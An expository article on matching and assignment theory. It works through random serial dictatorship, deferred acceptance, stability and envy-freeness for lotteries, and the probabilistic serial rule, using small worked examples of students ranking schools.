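# Stability and envy-freeness in matching, and why they conflict with rank efficiency and strategyproofness

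## The assignment problem and the terms needed to judge a rule

A matching rule is a procedure for assigning schools, flats, courses or jobs to people based on their rankings. Cities use such rules to place children in public schools and tenants in public housing, and universities use them for dormitory rooms and course seats. Money plays little or no part in these markets, so the rule, rather than prices, has to determine who gets the popular places. Hylland and Zeckhauser began the economic study of the problem in 1979, with student housing in mind. In *School Choice* (2003), Abdulkadiroglu and Sönmez examined school assignment plans then in use, including those of Boston, Columbus, Minneapolis and Seattle, found serious shortcomings and proposed two alternatives.

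### What the designer starts with

The standard description of a school choice problem, as in *The structure of priority in the school choice problem*, consists of a set of students, a set of schools, the number of seats at each school, each student's ranking of the schools, and each school's priority order over the students. There must be enough seats for everyone. The students' rankings are strict, meaning that no student is indifferent between two schools. Priorities often have ties, because a district sorts children into broad groups, such as those with a sibling at the school, and has no reason to rank the children within a group. Districts can break the ties at random and then run the rule as if the priorities were strict, as *Designing Random Allocation Mechanisms* (Budish, Che and colleagues, 2013) describes.

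A school's priorities differ from preferences in that the district sets and publishes them, so the school cannot misreport them. Parking spaces and dormitory rooms usually have no priorities, and the "schools" are then just items to be assigned. In a labour market, workers and firms both have preferences, and a firm may have as much reason as a worker to misreport them.

A matching μ gives each student i one school, written μ(i), and puts no more students in a school than it has seats. Three students and three schools with one seat each are enough to show most of what follows. Ana and Ben both rank the schools A, B, C. Cleo ranks them A, C, B. Six matchings are possible:

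| Ana | Ben | Cleo | Ranks received | Rank sum | Pareto efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | 1, 2, 2 | 5 | yes |
| B | A | C | 2, 1, 2 | 5 | yes |
| B | C | A | 2, 3, 1 | 6 | yes |
| C | B | A | 3, 2, 1 | 6 | yes |
| A | C | B | 1, 3, 3 | 7 | no |
| C | A | B | 3, 1, 3 | 7 | no |

The last column needs a definition. Write rankᵢ(s) for the place of school s on student i's list, with 1 for the first choice. A matching μ is Pareto efficient if no other matching ν has

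rankᵢ(ν(i)) ≤ rankᵢ(μ(i)) for every student i, with < for at least one student.

A matching is Pareto efficient if nobody can move to a better school without somebody else moving to a worse one. The two matchings in which Cleo gets B fail this test, because Cleo and whoever holds C both have their last choice and would gain from swapping. The two matchings in which Cleo gets A pass, although their rank sum is 6 and a sum of 5 is possible. In the fourth row, Cleo is one place better off than in the first and Ana is two places worse off. The fourth row is still Pareto efficient because any move back would hurt Cleo.

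Designers look for three other properties. A matching is stable if nobody has an unacceptable partner and no student and school would both prefer each other to what the matching gives them. An assignment is envy-free if no student prefers another student's share to their own. It is rank efficient if no other feasible assignment puts at least as many students in their top k choices for every k, and more for some k.

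### From a table of chances to an actual draw

Ana and Ben submitted identical lists, yet one of them does better than the other in each of the six matchings. The usual remedy is a lottery. A random assignment is a table with a row for each student and a column for each school, where each entry is the probability that the student gets that school. Every row sums to 1, and so does every column when each school has one seat and there are as many schools as students.

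Such a table gives each student's chances separately, but an administrator still has to assign each student to a particular school. If Ana and Ben each have a half chance of getting the only seat at A, two independent coin flips would give it to both of them a quarter of the time, so the draws have to be coordinated. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem shows that this is always possible for a square table of non-negative numbers whose rows and columns each sum to 1. Any such table is a weighted average of matchings, so the administrator can draw one matching at random, using the weights as probabilities.

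Procaccia (2026), in *Random Assignment*, a set of Harvard lecture slides, gives a small table that shows how this works (with the schools renamed here as X, Y and Z):

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Student 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Student 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

We start with a matching that uses only positive entries, such as student 1 to X, 2 to Y and 3 to Z. Its smallest entry is 1/2, so we give this matching probability 1/2 and subtract 1/2 from each of its three cells. Every row and column of the remainder sums to 1/2. We next take out the matching of 1 to Y, 2 to X and 3 to Z, with probability 1/6. This leaves only the matching of 1 to Z, 2 to X and 3 to Y, with probability 1/3. Drawing one of the three matchings with these probabilities gives every student exactly the chances in the table.

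The procedure must end, because each round empties at least one cell. It also cannot get stuck while probability remains. The rows of any k students add up to k times the common row sum, and each column has the same sum as a single row, so these students must have positive chances at k or more schools. Hall's marriage theorem then guarantees a matching that uses only positive cells.

A table of probabilities can also be split into matchings when schools have several seats. Budish and colleagues do this for four students and three schools, one of them with two seats, using three matchings with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and they give a fast algorithm for the general case. They also worked out which extra constraints a lottery can respect, such as a cap on the number of students from one district at one school. The constraints qualify if they can be divided into two families so that any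 two in the same family cover cells of the table that are either nested or disjoint. The row constraints form one family and the column constraints the other. A cap on one group at one school covers part of a column, so it can join the column family.

Other constraints can make the method fail. Suppose two students each have a half chance of each of two schools, and the district requires that either student 1 gets the second school or student 2 gets the first, but not both. The table complies on average, because the probabilities of these two assignments sum to one. But only two matchings are possible, one with both assignments and one with neither, so no draw complies.

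### Comparing lotteries when only rankings are known

Would Ana take a certain place at B over a coin flip between A and C? Her list doesn't settle it. Most rules collect nothing beyond rankings, so the theory compares lotteries only where a ranking is enough to decide. Let Pᵢ(k) be the chance that table P gives student i one of their k favourite schools. Student i's lottery in P stochastically dominates their lottery in another table Q if

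Pᵢ(k) ≥ Qᵢ(k) for every k,

and the dominance is strict if > holds for some k. In words, the first lottery is at least as likely to deliver a top choice, at least as likely to deliver one of the top two, and so on down the list. For Ana, a sure B gives the cumulative chances 0, 1, 1 and the coin flip gives 1/2, 1/2, 1. Neither dominates.

Many pairs of lotteries are like that, which is the price of the definition. Where it does give a verdict, though, the verdict holds for every way of valuing the schools that fits the ranking. Let u(1) > u(2) > … > u(n) be what a student's first, second and later choices are worth to them. The expected value of a lottery with cumulative chances P(k) is

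u(n) + [u(1) − u(2)]·P(1) + [u(2) − u(3)]·P(2) + … + [u(n−1) − u(n)]·P(n−1).

Every bracket is positive, so higher cumulative chances mean a higher expected value, whatever the size of the gaps. Conversely, if one lottery has a lower cumulative chance at some k, a student for whom the gap between choice k and choice k+1 is much larger than the other gaps will prefer the other lottery.

Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2001), in *A new solution to the random assignment problem*, used this comparison to define efficiency for lotteries. A table P is ordinally efficient if no other table Q has

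Qᵢ(k) ≥ Pᵢ(k) for every student i and every k, with > for at least one i and k.

An assignment is ordinally efficient if no reshuffling of the chances gives some student a better lottery without giving another student one that is worse or can't be compared with the old one from that student's ranking alone. Ex post efficiency is an older and weaker requirement that the lottery draw only Pareto-efficient matchings. Rank efficiency is stronger than both (Mennle and Seuken 2013, *Hybrid Mechanisms*).

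Strategyproofness uses the same comparison. Let f(R) be the table that a rule produces when the reported rankings are R, and let R′ be the same reports except that student i has submitted a different list. The rule is strategyproof if, for every student i, every R in which i's list is true and every such R′,

fᵢ(R)(k) ≥ fᵢ(R′)(k) for every k,

where i's true ranking determines which schools count as the top k. Whatever the others report, no lie improves a student's chance of getting one of their k favourite schools, for any k. Basteck and Ehlers (2026), in *Strategy-Proof and Minimally Wasteful Random Assignment*, note that this amounts to saying that the true list maximises expected utility for every utility function compatible with the ranking. A family therefore needs no theory of what other families will do.

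Strategyproofness means that students cannot gain by lying about their preferences, but it is a poor predictor of whether families will report them truthfully. In *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026), groups of 18 parents competed for 18 seats at seven schools, with real money depending on the result. Under deferred acceptance, students apply in order of preference and schools hold the best applicants so far. This rule is strategyproof for students, yet only 26% of the parents reported truthfully under it, even though 88% of all subjects had passed a comprehension quiz.

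### Random serial dictatorship

The simplest lottery rule in wide use is random serial dictatorship (RSD), also called random priority. It puts the students in a random order, every order being equally likely, and each in turn takes their favourite among the schools with seats left. If SD(σ, R) is the matching that results from order σ, then

RSD(R) = (1/n!) × the sum of SD(σ, R) over all n! orders σ.

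Offices, parking spaces and dormitory rooms are often assigned this way, and Manea (2009) mentions the method's use in the third round of New York City's student placement.

Ana, Ben and Cleo have six possible orders. If Ana comes first she takes A, and then Ben takes B and Cleo takes C whichever of them goes next, because they want different things. If Ben comes first he takes A, Ana gets B and Cleo again gets C. Only when Cleo comes first does second place matter: she takes A, the next student takes B, and the last is left with C. Counting the orders gives this table:

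| | A | B | C | Expected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 11/6 |
| Ben | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 11/6 |
| Cleo | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 5/3 |

The average rank under RSD is 16/9, or about 1.78. The lowest possible average is 5/3, or about 1.67. RSD doesn't reach it because Cleo chooses first in a third of the orders and takes A.

The rule is strategyproof because the students ahead of a given student choose without regard to her list. Her list therefore doesn't affect which schools remain at her turn, only which of them she gets, and her true list gets her the best one. This holds for every order, so it also holds for the lottery. If Ana puts B first in the hope of securing it, her chances of A, B and C change from 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 to 0, 5/6 and 1/6. Her chance of C stays the same, and her entire chance of A moves to B, which she likes less.

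Each matching that RSD produces is Pareto efficient. Any different matching makes at least one student worse off, namely the first one in the order whose school changes. Everyone earlier keeps the same school, so this student's new school was still available when they chose, and they picked one they preferred.

The table as a whole can still be wasteful. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez's *Ordinal Efficiency and Dominated Sets of Assignments* discusses an example from Bogomolnaia and Moulin in which students 1 and 2 rank four schools A, B, C, D, while students 3 and 4 rank them B, A, D, C. RSD gives every student their first, second, third and fourth choices with probabilities 5/12, 1/12, 5/12 and 1/12. Another lottery gives everyone their first choice half the time and their third choice half the time, which is better for all four. The loss comes from orders like the one in which student 2 goes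 first and student 1 second, leaving student 1 with B. Similarly, when student 4 goes first and student 3 second, student 3 ends up with A. Student 1 would trade that chance of B for student 3's chance of A, and student 3 would agree, but the two chances come from different draws, so there is nothing to trade within any one draw.

The same paper shows that a table alone may not reveal whether the matchings drawn from it are Pareto efficient. In an example with the same four students, a lottery over two Pareto-efficient matchings and a lottery over two inefficient ones produce the same table. An administrator who starts from a table therefore has to check which matchings the software uses to produce it. If the table is ordinally efficient, all of those matchings are Pareto efficient, because replacing an inefficient one with a Pareto improvement would produce a table that dominates the original.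 The example with Ana, Ben and Cleo can't show any of this because ex post and ordinal efficiency coincide when there are three or fewer students (Mennle and Seuken, 2016, *Two New Impossibility Results for the Random Assignment Problem*).

A related loss appears when students may prefer no place to some of the schools. Basteck and Ehlers give a case with four students and three schools in which RSD leaves one student without a place in 4 of the 24 orders, and in 4 others leaves empty a school that this student would accept. They also prove that no rule can guarantee that this kind of waste stays below 1/6 if it is strategyproof and ex post efficient and gives students with identical rankings identical lotteries.

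Suppose every student prefers any school to none. Bogomolnaia and Moulin showed that with three students and three schools, RSD is then the only rule that meets those three requirements, so a designer who insists on all three must give Ana, Ben and Cleo exactly the chances in the table above. Ben Zaquen and Holzman (2026), in *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness*, identified every market size for which RSD is the only such rule. These are markets with two or three students and at least two schools, and markets with four students and exactly four schools. In every other market with at least two students and two schools, other rules also meet the three requirements.

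## Requiring stability: finding and checking a stable matching

Random serial dictatorship puts all students in a single queue, and most school districts can't do that. Abdulkadiroglu and Sönmez describe state and local laws in the United States that give children priority at a school if they live in its attendance area, have a sibling there, or need a bilingual programme that it offers. The same child can be near the front of the queue at one school and near the back at another. Stability is the usual way to turn these priorities into a condition on the matching.

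### When stability is the right demand

Stability matters most in markets where both sides can make their own arrangements. Suppose a clearinghouse sends a worker to her third-choice firm, but her first-choice firm prefers her to someone it was sent. She can call that firm, which can then hire her and drop the other person. Decerf, Haeringer and Van der Linden (2024) explain in *Incontestable Assignments* that such side deals weaken the incentive to take part in the clearinghouse and can cause market failure, but that stability doesn't always prevent such failure.

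A public school usually can't admit a child on its own, so this argument has little force in school choice. The case for stability there is that priorities are rights. A family that loses a place to a child with lower priority can object that the district broke its own rules, and Kwon and Shorrer note that this may justify complaints or lawsuits. Abdulkadiroglu and Sönmez cite a Wisconsin case from 2000 in which the court called it arbitrary for a district to admit three students in spite of its class-size guidelines and then refuse a fourth without explanation.

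A district can interpret priorities less strictly. Abdulkadiroglu and Sönmez also consider an interpretation in which a higher priority gives a student a better opportunity to get into a school, other things being equal, and the student may trade that opportunity for a place elsewhere. A designer who accepts this interpretation does not need full stability.

Decerf and colleagues argue that stability may be too strict a requirement even where priorities are rights, because families often can't tell when someone has violated them. When appeals are due, a family typically knows its own result and the schools' priorities, capacities and enrolment, but not where other children went. This is sometimes enough to prove a complaint. Suppose Cleo has the highest priority at all three schools in the running example, Ana comes next and Ben is last. Ana can prove that she should have A or B, because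 Cleo is the only student ahead of her and can't fill both. Decerf and colleagues call an assignment incontestable if no student can prove a complaint this way. All stable matchings are incontestable, and so are some unstable ones that are better for some students and worse for none.

### Blocking pairs and the parts of stability

A student i and a school s form a blocking pair in a matching μ if i prefers s to μ(i), and s either has an empty seat or has admitted somebody with lower priority than i. A stable matching has no blocking pair and gives nobody an unacceptable partner, which amounts to three conditions:

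- Individual rationality: no student gets a school that they like less than having no place. In a labour market, no firm gets an unacceptable worker either.
- No justified envy: if i prefers s to μ(i), every student at s has higher priority there than i.
- Non-wastefulness: if i prefers s to μ(i), then s has no empty seat.

The terms vary between authors, which can mislead readers comparing results. Freer and colleagues use "justified envy" for every blocking pair, including those with an empty seat. Wu and Roth, in *The Lattice of Envy-Free Matchings*, call a matching "envy-free" if it is individually rational and has no justified envy, even if it wastes seats. Under their definition, a matching that places no students is envy-free. Both usages differ from the sense of envy-freeness in which nobody prefers another person's share, regardless of priorities.

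Wu and Roth have good reason to allow empty seats, because retirements create them. When a professor at Harvard retires, Harvard may hire from MIT, MIT may then hire from Stanford, and so on. If the market was stable before the retirement, the only blocking pairs afterwards involve vacant positions. If each university with a vacancy then makes an offer to the person it likes best among those who would come, and each person takes their best offer, nobody who moves is worse off and no justified envy arises. The chain must therefore end, and it ends in a stable matching. If hiring stops early, some positions stay vacant that could have been filled. A matching without justified envy never fills more positions in total than a stable one, so leaving those seats empty doesn't help fill others.

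### Deferred acceptance

Gale and Shapley (1962), in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, proved that a stable matching always exists by giving a procedure that finds one:

1. Every student applies to their first choice.
2. Each school provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of seats, and rejects the rest.
3. Every rejected student applies to the next acceptable school on their list. Each school compares the new applicants with those it already holds, keeps the ones with the highest priority and rejects the rest.
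4. Step 3 repeats until every student either has a provisional place or has run out of acceptable schools. The provisional places then become final.

When every school gives priority to Cleo, then Ana, then Ben, all three students first apply to A, which holds Cleo. Ana and Ben then apply to B, which holds Ana. Ben applies to C, and the procedure stops with Cleo at A, Ana at B and Ben at C.

The procedure must end because no student applies to the same school twice. With n students and n one-seat schools, where everyone finds every school acceptable, Gale and Shapley put the limit at n² − 2n + 2 rounds. We can get this number by counting applications. The procedure stops once every school has had an applicant, so at least one school receives only one application. The other n − 1 schools receive at most n each, for a total of at most n² − n + 1. Students make n of these applications in the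 first round and at least one in each later round. For three students the limit is five rounds, and the example above took three.

To see that the result is stable, suppose a student prefers school s to their final assignment. They must have applied to s and been rejected. A school rejects an acceptable applicant only when it has enough applicants with higher priority to fill its seats, and afterwards it replaces students only with others of higher priority. So s ends up full of students with higher priority than the one it rejected, and there is no justified envy or wasted seat. The result is also individually rational, because students never apply to unacceptable schools.

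This proof concerns the rankings that students submit. Freer and colleagues point out that a family that misreports its preferences may have justified envy under its true preferences, even though the procedure respected every priority under the submitted rankings.

*MenuNet* (Sun and Yokoo, 2026) lists medical residencies, school choice in New York City and Chile, college admissions in India and daycare in Japan among the uses of stable matching. All of these markets have two distinct sides, and the guarantee that a stable matching exists depends on this. Gale and Shapley give an example in which four boys have to form two pairs of roommates. The first boy likes the second best, the second likes the third best and the third likes the first best, while all three rank the fourth boy last. Whoever shares with the fourth boy would prefer either of the other two, and one of those two likes him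 best, so every pairing has a blocking pair.

### Why it matters which side applies

There can be several stable matchings, and the two sides disagree about which is best. Gale and Shapley show this with an example like the following, told here with workers and firms, each firm having one job:

| Worker | Worker's ranking | Firm | Firm's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X, Y, Z | X | 2, 3, 1 |
| 2 | Y, Z, X | Y | 3, 1, 2 |
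| 3 | Z, X, Y | Z | 1, 2, 3 |

If the workers apply, each gets their first choice and every firm gets its last. This matching is stable because no worker wants to move. If the firms make the offers, every firm gets its first choice and every worker gets their last. In the only other stable matching, worker 1 goes to Y, worker 2 to Z and worker 3 to X, and every worker and firm gets their second choice.

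Deferred acceptance favours the side that applies. When students apply, every student likes the result at least as much as any other stable matching. To prove this, call a school possible for a student if some stable matching sends the student there, and suppose the procedure rejects a student from a possible school. The first time this happens, some school s rejects a student i because it has filled its seats with students of higher priority. Only impossible schools have rejected those students so far, so each of them prefers s to every other school that is possible for them. Take a stable matching that sends i to s. Since i takes one of the seats, this matching must send at least one of those students, say j, to an outcome that j likes less than s. But j has higher priority than i at s, so j and s block the matching, which contradicts its stability.

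The student-optimal stable matching is also the worst stable matching for the schools. More generally, if we take any two stable matchings and give each student whichever of their two schools they prefer, we get another stable matching, and no school prefers it to either of the original two. Wu and Roth trace this result to John Conway.

In school choice, the conflict between the two sides is easy to settle. Schools have priorities instead of preferences, so the district can have the students apply without harming anyone's interests. An unstable matching may still be better than the resulting stable one for some students and worse for none, and we weigh this loss later, when comparing stability with efficiency. In a labour market, both sides have preferences, so the designer has to favour one, and deferred acceptance is strategyproof only for the side that applies.

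The same jobs stay vacant whichever side applies. Alvin Roth showed in 1986 that a hospital with unfilled positions in one stable matching gets exactly the same doctors in every stable matching, a result economists call the Rural Hospital Theorem. A health ministry therefore can't get more doctors into remote hospitals by choosing a different stable matching.

### Checking a matching for blocking pairs

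It is easy to check whether software has produced a stable matching. For each school, the checker records whether there is an empty seat and which admitted student has the lowest priority. It then goes down each student's list from the top, stopping at the school the student was assigned. Any school above that one forms a blocking pair with the student if it has an empty seat, or if the student has higher priority there than its lowest-priority admitted student. If students may reject some schools, the checker also has to confirm that each student's assigned school is acceptable to them. This takes at most one check per student-school pair, so a district with 10,000 students and 100 schools needs at most a million checks, or 100,000 if families list no more than ten schools.

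The running example, with the priorities Cleo, Ana, Ben at every school, gives these results:

| Ana | Ben | Cleo | Rank sum | Blocking pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | 5 | Cleo–A |
| B | A | C | 5 | Cleo–A, Ana–A |
| B | C | A | 6 | none |
| C | B | A | 6 | Ana–B |
| A | C | B | 7 | Cleo–A, Cleo–C |
| C | A | B | 7 | Cleo–A, Cleo–C, Ana–A |

Only the outcome of deferred acceptance is stable, and neither of the two matchings with the lowest rank sum is.

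A formula can do the same check when each school has one seat, every student finds every school acceptable and priorities are strict. Let P(i, s) be 1 if student i gets school s and 0 otherwise. The matching is stable if, for every i and s,

P(i, s) + (sum of P(i, t) over schools t that i prefers to s) + (sum of P(j, s) over students j with higher priority than i at s) ≥ 1.

The left side is 0 exactly when i has neither s nor anything better and s has nobody with higher priority than i, which is what it means for i and s to block. For example, all three terms are 0 for Cleo and A in the first row of the table. *Minimizing Instability in Strategy-Proof Matching Mechanism Using A Linear Programming Approach* (Sugano, 2025) adds up the amounts by which the left side falls short of 1. For a single matching, this total is the number of blocking pairs. The formula also works when the entries are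 probabilities, so the total measures the instability of lotteries too, and an optimiser can minimise it.

### Stability for lotteries

A random assignment is ex post stable if some lottery over stable matchings produces it. Ex ante stability is a condition on the assignment probabilities. It is violated if a student has a positive chance of a school they like less than school s while someone with lower priority at s has a positive chance of s. If students can end up unmatched, the definition must treat being unmatched as another possible outcome, as *Deep Learning for Two-Sided Matching* (Ravindranath, Feng and colleagues, 2021) does.

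Aziz and Klaus (2017), in *Random Matching under Priorities*, show the difference with the same rankings as in the table of workers and firms above. Toss a coin between the matching that is best for the workers and the one that is best for the firms:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Worker 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Worker 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Both matchings are stable, so the table is ex post stable. But it is not ex ante stable, because worker 1 has a half chance of Z and would rather have Y, and Y prefers worker 1 to worker 2, who has a half chance of Y. In the actual draws, worker 2 gets Y only when worker 1 gets X, which worker 1 prefers to Y. When worker 1 gets Z, Y goes to worker 3, whom Y ranks first.

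When priorities are strict, the formula for single matchings is also an exact test of ex post stability. For worker 1 and Y, the sum is 0 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, which is exactly the minimum required.

One reason to want the stricter condition, ex ante stability, is that families usually see only their own odds, so it is natural to define fairness in terms of those odds, as Kesten and Ünver (2015) point out in *A theory of school-choice lotteries*. Another reason is practical, because the same table of odds can come from different lotteries. Aziz and Klaus consider the table that gives each of the three workers a one-third chance of each firm. An even lottery over the three stable matchings produces this table, but so does an even lottery over the three unstable ones. Ex ante stability rules out such tables, because any unstable matching that the lottery could select would create envy in the table.

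With strict priorities, requiring a table to be ex ante stable leaves little to randomise, because each student can then have a positive chance at no more than two schools.

Ties in priorities allow more randomness, but deferred acceptance with random tie-breaking can still violate ex ante stability. In an example from Kesten and Ünver, a student loses the draw for her favourite school half the time. She then gets her second choice unless a student with higher priority there has lost a separate draw. Both lose a quarter of the time, and she gets her third choice. In a different quarter of the draws, a student with lower priority than hers gets the seat at her second choice.

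In their other example, students 1 and 2 rank the same school first and tie for priority there, so a draw decides between them. If student 2 wins, student 1 applies to another school and displaces student 3. Student 3 then applies to the first school, where they have the highest priority, and displaces student 2. As a result, student 1 gets the seat half the time and student 2 never gets it.

These examples were constructed to illustrate the problem, which may be small in practice. Kesten and Ünver simulated the rule with aggregate statistics from Boston and found very little ex ante justified envy.

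### When the priorities are only lottery numbers

When there are no priorities, as with dormitory rooms, an administrator could still run deferred acceptance by drawing one random order of the students and using it as the priority order for every room. This is equivalent to random serial dictatorship.

The first student in the order is never rejected, so they get their first choice. The next student can lose a seat only to the first, so they get their favourite among the remaining seats. The same reasoning applies down the order, so every student gets the seat they would have picked in turn. Averaging over all orders gives the RSD table. Abdulkadiroglu and Sönmez note that the same happens with top trading cycles, a rule in which students trade their priorities.

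Stability then serves no purpose that the designer cares about. The matching that gives A to Ana, B to Ben and C to Cleo has a rank sum of 5, one less than that of the stable matching, and its only blocking pair is Cleo and A. That pair is a serious objection if Cleo has priority at A because she has a sibling there, but if she has priority only because a lottery drew her name first, the administrator has no reason to give up the better rank sum.

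If a district uses a lottery only to break ties within priority groups, an audit should compare students by group and ignore their lottery numbers. A student then has justified envy only towards someone in a strictly lower group. A matching that is stable in this sense always exists, because deferred acceptance finds one however the ties are broken. Ruling out envy between students in the same group as well could be impossible, because two of them may want the same last seat.

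### Constraints that rule out stability

So far the only limit has been the number of seats at each school. Many real markets have other limits, and with these there may be no stable matching. Japan, for example, has capped the number of medical residents in each region since 2009 so that enough doctors go to rural hospitals. Sun and Yokoo also mention minimum enrolments, diversity rules and couples who want residencies together.

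Their example has two students and two schools, with money for only one place across both. Student 1 prefers school 2 but has higher priority at school 1, and student 2 prefers school 1 but has higher priority at school 2. A seat now counts as wasted if a student would like to move to it and that move alone would break no limit.

- If student 1 gets school 2, student 2 has justified envy, because they have higher priority there and no place at all.
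- If student 1 gets school 1, the matching is wasteful, because student 1 would rather be at school 2 and the move would still use only one place.
- The same two problems arise if the place goes to student 2.
- If nobody gets the place, it is plainly wasted.

A designer in this position has to accept either some justified envy or some waste. Wu and Roth report a result by Kamada and Kojima that, for one class of constraints, if waste is accepted, all doctors like the same matching best among those without justified envy. The example falls outside that class. Sending student 1 to school 1 avoids justified envy, and so does sending student 2 to school 2, but each student prefers the matching that gives them the place. Sun and Yokoo suggest tossing a coin to decide which student gets their first choice. This gives both an equal chance, but whoever loses the toss still has justified envy.

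## Requiring envy-freeness: the definitions and how to meet them

When nobody has a priority, a designer needs a standard of fairness that doesn't depend on priorities. In Uruguay's housing cooperatives, for example, families help construct a building and then have to divide its flats. Regulation generally rules out prices and prescribes a random assignment, unless the families unanimously agree on another procedure. *Rawlsian Assignments* (Demeulemeester and Pereyra, 2026) examines preference data from 24 of these cooperatives.

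A natural requirement here is that no family prefers another family's share. This rules out all envy, whereas envy is justified only if it involves a violated priority. The requirement would make little sense in a district that gives siblings priority. A child without a sibling at a popular school may envy a child admitted through sibling priority, but the district intended to favor the child with the sibling.

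### One matching is rarely enough

Suppose there are as many students as items and everyone gets one item. A student who misses their first choice envies whoever has it, so a matching is envy-free only if everyone gets their first choice. That requires every student to have a different first choice. If rankings are random, the chance of this with n students is n!/nⁿ, which is 2/9 for three students and about 1 in 2,800 for ten.

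Spare items make envy-freeness easier to achieve because the administrator can leave a contested item unassigned. *Envy-Freeness in House Allocation Problems* (Gan, Suksompong and Voudouris, 2019) gives an example with two people and three houses. One person ranks the houses X, Y, Z and the other ranks them X, Z, Y. If X stays empty, the first can have Y and the second Z, and neither envies the other. But this isn't Pareto efficient, since moving either person to X would give them a house they prefer without giving the other a worse one.

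Gan and colleagues also give a fast test for whether an envy-free matching exists. When rankings are strict, the test repeatedly deletes any house that two people both rank first among the remaining houses, because at least one of them would envy whoever received it. The test ends when all the favourites differ, which gives an envy-free matching, or when there are fewer houses than people, which means that none exists.

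This approach can require many spare houses. Gan and colleagues prove that, with n people and random rankings, an envy-free matching almost certainly exists in large markets if there are at least c·n·ln n houses, for a constant c greater than e. For 100 people, that formula gives more than 1,250 houses.

### Defining envy-freeness for lotteries

Without spare items, the designer has to compare students' chances instead. Let Pᵢ(k) again be the chance that table P gives student i one of their k favourite items, and let Pⱼ(k; i) be the chance that student j's lottery gives one of *student i's* k favourites. There are three common requirements, and the prefix "sd" stands for stochastic dominance:

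- The table is sd-envy-free if Pᵢ(k) ≥ Pⱼ(k; i) for all students i and j and every k.
- It is weakly sd-envy-free if there are no students i and j such that Pⱼ(k; i) ≥ Pᵢ(k) for every k, with > for some k.
- It satisfies equal treatment of equals if students with identical rankings get identical lotteries.

The first requirement implies the other two. If two students have the same ranking, each one's lottery must be at least as good as the other's at every k, so the lotteries are identical.

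Weak sd-envy-freeness and equal treatment of equals do not imply each other. Suppose three students all rank the items a, b, c. Two of them get a or c with equal chances, and the third gets b for certain. Neither lottery dominates the other, so the table is weakly sd-envy-free, but it treats equals unequally. Conversely, equal treatment does not restrict what students with different rankings get, so it allows one of them to get a shared favourite for certain, which violates weak sd-envy-freeness.

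Authors don't always say which form they mean. *A Note on the Assignment Problem with Uniform Preferences* (Sethuraman and Ye, 2018) uses "envy-free" for the strong form. *Tight Efficiency Bounds for the Probabilistic Serial and Related Mechanisms* (Garg, Tao and Végh, 2025) words its ordinal definition in the weak form, but concludes from it that nobody envies anyone else under any values that fit the rankings. Only the strong form guarantees this. In the example above, a student with an even chance of a or c would envy the student with b if b were worth nearly as much as a.

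Envy-freeness alone is easy to achieve, because giving everyone an equal chance of every item is sd-envy-free. *Two axiomatic approaches to the probabilistic serial mechanism* (Hashimoto, Hirata and colleagues, 2014) discusses two people who want different items and get each item half the time. Neither envies the other, but both would be better off if each took their favourite. Avoiding envy without this kind of waste is harder.

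### Testing a table

Consider a second example with three students and three items. Student 1 ranks them a, b, c, student 2 ranks them a, c, b, and student 3 ranks them b, a, c. Random serial dictatorship (RSD) gives this table:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Student 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Student 3 | 0 | 5/6 | 1/6 |

To test it, take each student in turn, put the columns in that student's order of preference, and add up every row from the left. The student's own running total must be at least as high as everyone else's at each step. For student 1 the totals are:

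| Judged by student 1 | a | a or b | a, b or c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own lottery | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Student 2's lottery | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Student 3's lottery | 0 | 5/6 | 1 |

The table is not sd-envy-free, because student 3 has a 5/6 chance of an item that student 1 ranks in the top two, and student 1 has only a 2/3 chance. Whether student 1 envies student 3 depends on how much student 1 likes b. If student 1 values a at 1 and c at 0, they envy student 3 when they value b at more than 3/4. The table is still weakly sd-envy-free, because student 1 has a better chance of getting a than student 3 does. Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that RSD always satisfies this weak form.

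The largest shortfall also measures how bad the envy could be. If a student's best item is worth 1 and their worst 0, they can't gain more than this shortfall by taking the other student's lottery, whatever the other items are worth. In this example, the largest shortfall is 1/6. With n students and n items, the test takes about n³ comparisons. Software that works with decimals should allow a small tolerance so that rounding errors don't show up as envy.

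### Probabilistic serial

Bogomolnaia and Moulin proposed a rule, probabilistic serial (PS), that is both sd-envy-free and ordinally efficient. It treats each item as a cake that students eat together:

1. At time 0, each student starts eating their favourite item. All students eat at the same speed, one whole item per unit of time.
2. When an item runs out, the students who were eating it move to their favourite among the items that are left.
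3. At time 1, everyone has eaten one item's worth and stops. The fraction of each item that a student has eaten is their probability of getting it.

The administrator then splits the table into matchings and draws one, as with any random assignment. In the second example, the students eat as follows:

| Time | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/2 | a | a | b |
| 1/2 to 3/4 | b | c | b |
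| 3/4 to 1 | c | c | c |

Student 1 therefore gets a, b and c with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, student 2 with probabilities 1/2, 0 and 1/2, and student 3 with probabilities 0, 3/4 and 1/4. Students 1 and 3 now both have a 3/4 chance of getting a or b, which removes the envy.

To see why PS is always sd-envy-free, let t be the time when the last of any given student's k favourite items runs out. The student eats only these items until then, so their total share of them is t. Everyone eats at the same speed, so nobody else can have eaten more of these items by time t, and none are left afterwards.

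The order in which items run out also shows why PS is ordinally efficient. Suppose another table dominated the PS table. Some student would have less of an item s and more of an item r that they prefer to s. This student ate some of s under PS, so r must have run out before s did. Somebody else must now have less of r, and that student must have more of a third item that they prefer to r, which ran out earlier still. The chain would continue forever, which is impossible with a finite number of items.

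For Ana, Ben and Cleo, PS gives the same table as RSD. It does better in the earlier example with four students, where RSD was wasteful. Under PS, two students share A while the other two share B until both items run out at time 1/2, which produces the lottery that all four prefer to the RSD one.

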